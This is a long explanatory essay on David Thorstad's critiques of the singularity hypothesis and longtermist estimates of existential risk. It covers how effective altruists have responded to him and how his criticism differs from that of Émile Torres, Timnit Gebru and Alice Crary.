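The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Jacob Haimes, who hosts Into AI Safety, gives the example of a system that takes two months to produce a better version of itself, which then takes one month to do the same. If each step takes half as long as the one before, any number of steps will fit into four months (2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4). If every step instead takes two months and brings the same proportional gain, growth is still exponential, but only a limited number of steps fit into any given period.

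In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not adequately supported. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, and when some parts of research speed up, the slower parts limit overall progress. In chess and several other fields, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in performance. He also argues that the leading philosophical defences, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, do not overcome these doubts.

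Thorstad says people seldom respond with their own growth models, though he knows of some from the research group Epoch AI and from people at Open Philanthropy. Some tell him they never predicted accelerating growth, which he regards as retreating from the original claim. He has more sympathy for others who say AI could be dangerous without it. He also says the hypothesis was already losing popularity when he wrote the paper, around 2021. Any decline since then is therefore poor evidence of his influence.

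*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists the paper among sceptical analyses of rapid AI growth, but a citation in a literature review does not show that anyone lowered their estimate of existential risk.

At least one outside evaluator now takes seriously the possibility that AI might substantially speed up AI research. In May 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, criticised a risk report by the AI company Anthropic for missing this possibility. METR has since published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

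If AI made research markedly faster, that would count against one of Thorstad's reasons for doubt, because AI would be more than offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

But a singularity requires the acceleration to continue. If AI tools double the speed of research once and then have no further effect, models will improve at a faster but steady rate. Someone comparing only two periods could not distinguish this one-time speedup from the start of a series of ever shorter steps.

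Even some people who take rapid AI progress seriously expect bottlenecks. Philip Trammell published a report with Epoch AI in July 2026 arguing that a singularity could be delayed even after AI has automated research, because some work does not go faster when more workers do it at once. His argument resembles one of Thorstad's reasons for doubt, but there is no sign that Trammell took it from Thorstad.

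Thorstad's known writing on AI from 2026 is the post on *AI 2027* and the paper on power-seeking, and neither predicts how fast AI will improve. On the podcast he said he was hesitant about his ability to forecast, and that sceptics had embarrassed themselves by naming things AI would never do shortly before AI did them. Because of this caution, events have not refuted any forecast of his, but his readers also have little to put in place of the numbers he rejects. He said he thinks existential risk is "a lot lower than people think it is", but did not give a figure.

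He is also slow to address new evidence because of how he chooses which arguments to answer. In December 2024, Jonas Hallgren agreed that early arguments about power-seeking were not fully right, but pointed to later work on how evolution might favour selfish AI systems. Thorstad replied that he selects arguments largely by whether their authors can get them into top journals and conferences, and that he would be happy to address this one when it met that standard. Much of the evidence on AI progress now comes from companies and evaluators such as METR, so he may not respond to it for years under this rule.

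The pace of AI also matters to his argument about value. On the podcast, Thorstad said the most popular argument for the time of perils, in which AI becomes capable enough to remove every other danger, depends on something like a singularity. If AI progress keeps accelerating, effective altruists will have more reason to fear AI and more reason to think the future could be very safe if humanity survives it.

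Surveys of AI researchers can track estimates of risk over time, but they do not measure the effect of a blog. Thorstad cites two surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues, from 2016 and 2022, and both came out before he started the blog.

### Readers who changed their minds

There is better evidence that people have changed how they value existential risk reduction, though it comes from a few individuals. The Forum user mhendric, who often praises the blog, wrote in December 2024 that it had shifted their view "on a handful of issues", without saying which. Under the same post, Toby Tremlett of the EA Forum asked readers to recommend pieces that had changed their minds or given them a reason to act differently. Thorstad suggested topics for a debate week, but no reader named a post.

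In *Sensitive assumptions in longtermist modeling*, Owen Murphy (2024) says that he is sympathetic to longtermism as a philosophy but had often doubted that the projects it inspires are worth the money. For a long time he could offer little more than an incredulous stare, until Thorstad's blog and papers gave him specific objections. Murphy was already a sceptic, so the blog seems to have strengthened and explained his doubts more than it converted him.

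Murphy's post also applies Thorstad's assumptions more directly than anyone else's modelling does. He calculates how quickly the expected number of future years of life falls as total risk rises, then varies the size of the future population. Both of these points come from Thorstad. Murphy adds that a project's effect may fade with time, and that a large future population might contain so much suffering that its existence would be bad overall. Small, plausible changes in the assumptions can change a project's estimated value by an order of magnitude or more. He also includes the time of perils hypothesis as a counterargument.

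It is harder to connect Thorstad to the work of Rethink Priorities, an EA research organisation. In the May 2025 thread started by Mathers, the user JoshuaBlake wrote that Rethink Priorities had done a more comprehensive survey of models of future risk and population. Thorstad disputes these same inputs, but JoshuaBlake did not say whether the organisation did the survey in response to him.

Some readers still think the models they need do not exist. In December 2024 mhendric complained of having seen no new numerical comparison between longtermist projects and charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation since Thorstad's paper in *Ethics*. In Mathers's thread, Vasco Grilo said he knew of no model showing how lowering near-term extinction risk would raise the chance of lasting safety. He suspected that most efforts to prevent extinction in 2025 would only postpone it, perhaps to 2026.

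### Why the organisations have not replied

In the same comment, mhendric was disheartened that Thorstad's papers had not visibly influenced Open Philanthropy or the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. They thought the movement had acknowledged the papers briefly and then ignored them, and doubted that it would have treated a paper in *Science* or *Nature* that way. Five months later, Mathers asked whether any leading EA organisation, or at least any leading longtermist, had given an official or nearly official answer. People pointed him to arguments by individual researchers, but nobody cited a reply from an organisation.

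Trammell explained the lack of replies by saying that there was nothing new to answer. He wrote that when someone raises an objection that has already been rebutted, people who know the subject skim it and move on, while newcomers assume that nobody has replied. This may well explain the silence about "The scope of longtermism", but it is less convincing for the objection about background risk, which Trammell himself found reasonable. Thorstad has also left objections unanswered. Trammell had emailed him one about the time of perils in November and followed up in February, and Thorstad had said only that he was too busy to consider it.

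A user called JWS thought that longtermism had simply lost momentum. Only three of the 20 top posts under the Forum's longtermism tag were from the previous three years. JWS blamed longtermism's hostile reception outside EA in 2022 and the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor, in the same year. JWS also wanted any organisation that justifies its AI work on longtermist grounds to publish its model, including how long it expects the time of perils to last and how much its work reduces risk. JWS saw organisations' failure to do so as an example of what Thorstad calls the "regression to the inscrutable".

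Trammell then revised his explanation to say that people familiar with the subject had at first seen little to answer. By the time Thorstad's arguments had spread and he had made some original ones, most of the few people who worked on the case for longtermism had moved to other projects. Trammell thought that FTX had played only a small part in this, and that faster AI progress had convinced them that philosophers could do more good by working directly on AI.

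Some of them have since published work that fits this account. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Trammell's report on the singularity and a paper that Hilary Greaves wrote with four colleagues on measuring the automation of AI research. These publications show that they moved to work on AI, but not why. If Trammell is right about the reason, they left the debate because AI seemed more urgent, and Thorstad neither persuaded them nor drove them away.

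Thorstad wants philanthropists to spend less on existential risk and more on poverty and disease, but 80,000 Hours has moved in the opposite direction. By May 2025, Mathers was describing it as effectively committed entirely to AI risk. On the podcast, Thorstad said that movements like EA had shifted hundreds of millions of dollars a year, "if not billions", towards AI safety. Billions seems too high, based on Haimes's figures. He put all spending on AI safety in 2024 at about $180 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave about $136 million, and found that Open Philanthropy had given about twice as much to global health and wellbeing.

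An organisation can also accept Thorstad's arguments about the far future and still put AI first. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* defends AI safety work on the grounds that there is at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that people cannot be confident humanity would long survive it. If a project lowered the chance that all eight billion people now alive will die by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation. At $5,000 a life, Thorstad's own figure for what effective charities can do today, the project would be worth funding at any cost below $40 million, even if future generations counted for nothing.

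Thorstad's work on background risk and future population has almost no bearing on that calculation. To counter it, he would have to show that the danger from AI is very small or that the money would hardly reduce it. His arguments about probability therefore matter more to an organisation that defends its work this way, but there is the least evidence that these arguments have changed anyone's estimate.

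## How does Thorstad differ from critics such as Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru?

Thorstad mostly asks whether effective altruists have their numbers right, while other well-known critics think the movement would do harm even if the numbers were right. Émile Torres is a philosopher and historian who promoted longtermism for about a decade before turning against it. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI systems. Alice Crary is a moral philosopher at the New School in New York. The three agree on a good deal, but their main concerns differ, even between Gebru and Torres, who have written together.

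### The TESCREAL thesis

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (*First Monday*, 2024), Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could do any intellectual task a person can. In a summary on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute, they trace much of this ambition to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They say the link is a group of overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four concern remaking humanity through technology, creating superhuman AI and spreading into space. Rationalists try to improve how people reason.

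The acronym began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's 2023 conversation *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the two of them kept having to list several movements after each person's name. Nick Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s. He also helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

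Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper's historical argument. The first eugenicists, beginning with Francis Galton, tried to improve the population by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. A second wave emerged in the 1990s, after genetic engineering had made it seem possible to alter people within one generation. Twentieth-century eugenicists had also developed transhumanism. Gebru and Torres regard the TESCREAL ideologies as part of the second wave. They point to the movements' shared origins, their overlapping membership, and a common belief that technology will bring either paradise or extinction. They also find the old discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ, throughout the community. They say billionaires have given the community tens of billions of dollars.

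Gebru and Torres also argue, on engineering grounds, that attempts to build a system that is supposed to do everything are inherently unsafe, because nobody can design adequate tests for it. Engineers can test a system with a specific purpose because they know what it should and should not do. They say companies building do-everything systems can still call themselves "AI safety" organisations by warning of a future catastrophe, and so avoid responsibility for the harm they do now. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

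The engineering argument does not depend on the history. If nobody can test a general system properly, that is a problem regardless of who first wanted to build one, and it gets worse as AI systems become more capable. The history is weaker evidence against AGI or longtermism, because an idea that eugenicists developed may still be true. Its origins might, however, help to explain which harms its supporters overlook.

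Ozy Brennan makes the main objection to the label in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan accepts that the label captures something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he thinks it will kill everyone, and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both take liberal democracy for granted. But Brennan argues that Torres wrongly treats people who share some assumptions as believers in a single ideology. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

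Torres denied this in an FAQ published around the time Brennan's essay reached the EA Forum. Torres wrote there that they had never claimed everyone who identifies with one of the letters is a "TESCREAList", and that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare are not. Gebru and Torres also acknowledge in their paper that some people working on AGI do not hold these views. That answers the charge of lumping everyone together, but it also means that being an effective altruist is not enough to make someone a TESCREAList. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2024), who themselves criticise narrow ideas of machine intelligence, warn that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

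Brennan also thinks Torres and longtermists disagree mainly about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change will depend on whether they expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years. If Brennan is right, Thorstad's work on probabilities addresses the dispute more directly than a history of eugenics does.

### Gebru and the harms of AI today

Gebru came to the subject through her work on AI. In the Truthdig conversation she said that she is a technologist and reads these movements' writings only when she has to. She had first heard of effective altruism more than ten years earlier and disliked how abstract it was, but she could ignore it. Later, people with these views became central to the funding of her field, and she felt that "they're actually preventing me from doing my job".

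Google fired Gebru in 2020 for writing a paper about the costs of large language models and their tendency to promote racism, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). She recalls that when CNN asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about her concerns, he called them minuscule compared with his own. She thinks talk of extinction makes it easier to neglect people AI companies are already harming. Her examples include artists whose work the companies have taken and Kenyan workers traumatised by filtering ChatGPT's output.

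These harms are not evidence that AI won't also cause a catastrophe. But Gebru's point is about attention and money, and Thorstad makes a similar one in a series, begun in 2024, on the harms of trying to reduce existential risk. The series starts with distraction from other pressing problems and goes on to surveillance, delayed technology and inequality.

In her 2026 interviews, Gebru discusses industry as well as ideology. In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview for *Scientific American*, Satyanarayana (2026) asked her about the state of American science, and she called her own field "corporate-driven and sloppy". She said researchers test models on the data they trained them on and fail to document their work. She wants research funding that does not depend on corporations or the military, and she admires small organisations such as Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand company that builds tools for reviving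 languages. In November she told the journalist Gil Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that AI data centres are not really necessary. Her complaint about sloppiness is close to Thorstad's complaint that influential claims about AI are made without peer review, though she mostly criticises companies and he mostly criticises philosophers and forecasters.

### Torres and the charge of a cult

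In the Truthdig conversation, Torres, a former longtermist, gave three reasons for leaving. First, Torres read scholars who were not white men, and their work made the longtermist vision of the future look impoverished. Second, Torres came to think that the arguments in population ethics were weaker than longtermists needed. Third, Torres read about utopian movements that had turned violent, and noticed that many had combined a vision of paradise with the belief that the ends justify the means. Brennan replies that longtermists mostly treat the alarming conclusions of their thought experiments as paradoxes to solve, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on them.

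Torres now writes mainly for a general audience, in magazines and a newsletter. *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), in Current Affairs, is an interview with the magazine's editor. On a podcast, *Where "Effective Altruism" and "Longtermism" Go Wrong*, Torres complained that many effective altruists do not even consider colonialism or capitalism when they think about why people are poor.

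In December 2025 Torres went further in a long essay, "Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult — Here's Why", and repeated the charge in September 2026, as the AI company Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects the sale to bring the movement billions of dollars.

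Much of the September essay is about money and hypocrisy. William MacAskill encouraged Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, to earn as much as he could to give it away, and Bankman-Fried is now serving 25 years in prison. Torres accuses MacAskill and others of spreading the story that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, when he was flying on private jets and living in a $35 million penthouse. Torres also attacks the secret purchase of an $18.5 million country house near Oxford and compares the movement's leaders to televangelists.

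These episodes are better evidence of hypocrisy and poor judgment than of a cult. Evidence of a cult would show that leaders control members' lives or punish dissent. Torres's account of what happens to critics is more relevant to that charge.

Torres shares much of the longtermists' fear of a global catastrophe, while Thorstad doubts that this fear is justified. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres has written that if technology keeps advancing at its current rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if". Torres does reject the longtermists' hopes for the future and their moral theory, most of which Thorstad accepts.

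In that passage, Torres proposes slowing or stopping technological innovation. Brennan objects that this would cause far more deaths than anything longtermists propose. For most of history only about half of children lived to 15, and now 96% do, largely because of technology and economic growth. Torres distinguishes long-term thinking, such as concern about climate change and nuclear waste, from the longtermist aim of filling space with as many happy people as possible, and does not oppose caring about future generations.

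### Crary's rejection of the framework

Crary, an academic philosopher, is as hostile to the movement as Torres. She criticised the movement as a whole in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021) and longtermism in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). She thinks effective altruists go wrong as soon as they try to measure wellbeing from a detached point of view and add it up across countries, species and centuries. She argues that one can't understand what is wrong with racial oppression, for instance, without knowing its history and how institutions keep it going. In her view, people who leave that out tend to favour single interventions, such as medical programmes, over movements that challenge the causes of poverty.

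Some effective altruists reply that they can evaluate social movements too. Crary answers that their detached method would still prevent them from seeing the injustice those movements fight. This answer seems too quick, because a consequentialist can study the history of an injustice to find out which reforms would end it, and then compare the results with those of other projects. Crary argues more persuasively that, in practice, a movement that depends on billionaires has a reason not to examine how they became rich.

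Crary's criticism also applies to Thorstad's mathematics, although she does not discuss it. He and his opponents argue about how many times to count v, the value of a century of human life. Crary would object to counting it at all, because she sees no coherent abstract question about whether creating more happy people makes the world better. She thinks philosophers should "dissolve not solve" such puzzles.

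Crary would not be satisfied with Thorstad's practical alternative either. When the philosopher Peter Singer proposed that effective altruists give up their focus on extinction and go back to poverty and education, she called this a non-starter because the method would stay the same. She is also appalled that Toby Ord and MacAskill ask whether climate change would kill everyone or "only" billions. Thorstad asks the same question, but he does so to argue that extinction is very unlikely.

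| Critic | What they share with longtermists | Main target | Main audience | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | Most of the moral theory | Estimates of risk and value | Philosophers and effective altruists | Better research, and more money for poverty and disease |
| Torres | Concern for future generations and fear of new technology | Longtermist ideology, its history and its leaders | General readers | Reject longtermism and slow or stop innovation |
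| Gebru | A wish for safe AI, in a different sense | AI companies and the ideas and money behind them | AI researchers and the public | Narrower systems and independent funding |
| Crary | Concern for future people and for animals | The consequentialist method and the institutions it leaves alone | Academics and readers on the left | Movements for social change |

### Race science and Scott Alexander

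Thorstad also writes about power and prejudice in the movement. In his series on billionaire philanthropy, he asks where donors' wealth comes from and how much influence they should have in a democracy, which is also one of Crary's concerns. He discusses a racist email that Bostrom wrote in the 1990s, and the controversy after it came to light in 2023, in three posts. He wrote another series about *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a collection of critical essays that Crary co-edited, with posts on feminist care ethics and colonialism in vegan advocacy, and two on Crary's own critique. In her 2023 article, Crary cites Torres, whom she also thanks for helpful correspondence, but she does not cite Thorstad, whose blog was then only a few months old.

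In 2024 Thorstad began a series on "human biodiversity", which he calls the latest version of race science. Gebru and Torres explain racism in these circles by the origins of their ideas, while Thorstad concentrates on particular people and events. One post concerns Manifest, a conference on prediction markets, whose organisers invited the writer Richard Hanania to speak in 2023 and changed the invitation to a book signing after protests. In a later comment, Thorstad listed speakers he considers problematic from every year up to 2026. He thinks race science matters less in many parts of effective altruism than in the neighbouring rationalist community.

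Thorstad's post on Scott Alexander, a blogger popular in both communities, caused a dispute on the EA Forum in December 2024. The post opens with a leaked private email, allegedly by Alexander. A user named justsaying called Thorstad's treatment of Alexander "both unfair and unethical" and told him that the post "undermines your credibility elsewhere". The user thought Thorstad's case rested almost entirely on an unconfirmed email without its context, and that Alexander had pushed back against discussion of human biodiversity.

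Thorstad replied that he had used several other sources and had left out documents he could not authenticate to his satisfaction. He had labelled the email as alleged, said he could not confirm it, and promised to correct any mistake and apologise publicly. He had also asked Alexander about it. Alexander declined to comment and, as far as Thorstad knew, had never denied writing it. The post credits Alexander for a well-known criticism of the far-right reactionary movement. Another user, Jason, pointed out that the email was not new and that Alexander had had plenty of time to explain it.

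Silence makes a forgery less likely but does not prove that Alexander wrote the email, and Thorstad was open about the uncertainty. David Mathers, who mostly agreed with Thorstad about Alexander's views, objected to the claim about credibility. He wrote that readers can assess Thorstad's philosophical arguments for themselves, and that discounting them because of an unrelated post looked "worryingly like epistemic closure". He likewise still valued Alexander's writing on antidepressants.

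Mathers is right about the models, since anyone can check the arithmetic. Trust matters more for "Exaggerating the risks", because few readers will look up every source behind Thorstad's account of climate science or biology, but they can still check a sample.

### How effective altruists treat their critics

In March 2026 Thorstad praised effective altruists for how they handle criticism. In *Getting it right* he relies on the view that people reason mainly to defend what they already believe, so groups find the truth only if their members disagree openly. He thinks effective altruists do this unusually well. As evidence he cites their discussions of his own work, the contests and grants they have funded, and their replies to other critics, including Torres. He also mentions Concerned EAs, a group that published a detailed criticism of the movement in 2023. He concedes that many critics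 "feel that they have not been treated exactly as they would like".

Torres's experience is much worse than Thorstad's. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres describes the result of two years spent exposing what the article calls an "apocalypse cult". Another report, *The “Mark Fuentes” Article Is Libelous*, accuses the EA community of targeting critics with lies, harassment and threats of violence, and disputes a pseudonymous article about Torres's own conduct. Brennan accepts that Torres has received death threats and condemns them, but argues that no major or minor thinker in these movements supports harassment and that any large online community has a few people who threaten critics.

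Both accounts may be accurate, because effective altruists do not treat all critics alike. The user mhendric praised Thorstad's blog but said other critics often seemed to be arguing in bad faith or badly misinformed. The movement's good treatment of Thorstad is therefore weak evidence about how it would treat someone who called it racist or a cult.

Listening to criticism also does not always lead to change. Thorstad has noted that Open Philanthropy used to commission academic reviews of its better-known reports but did not always act on the unfavourable ones.

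### Is he too close to the movement?

Thorstad is persuasive to longtermists because he shares premises with them. To dismiss his arguments, they have to say which of his assumptions about risk or population is wrong, and why. They can dismiss Crary by saying that she rejects consequentialism, or Torres by saying that Torres's description of them is inaccurate.

Crary considers the philosopher Kieran Setiya's review of MacAskill's book one of the best critiques of longtermism, but "not critical enough", because Setiya treats the theory as a set of ideas and ignores its material effects. The same objection applies to Thorstad's papers. A donor convinced by them could move money from AI safety to malaria without having to consider whether one rich person should have so much power over either.

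Some academics think, for quite different reasons, that Thorstad takes the movement too seriously. By his account, a journal editor rejected his paper on power-seeking AI and described the arguments it criticised as ranging from "silly napkin-math" to "speculative metaphysics". In the version of "Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk" that he first submitted, Thorstad wrote that under many assumptions the value of reducing existential risk is far from astronomical. A referee found this too weak because they thought the only assumptions worth considering made the value extremely small. Thorstad changed the sentence to say that short-term projects would often do more good than long-term ones.

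If other philosophers follow that editor and refuse to discuss arguments they consider poor, the people who believe those arguments will hear few expert objections. That is a good reason for someone to do what Thorstad does, even if Crary is right that the deeper problem lies elsewhere. He has raised some of her questions in his series on billionaire philanthropy, but his case against longtermism doesn't depend on whether donors earned their money fairly or answer to the public.
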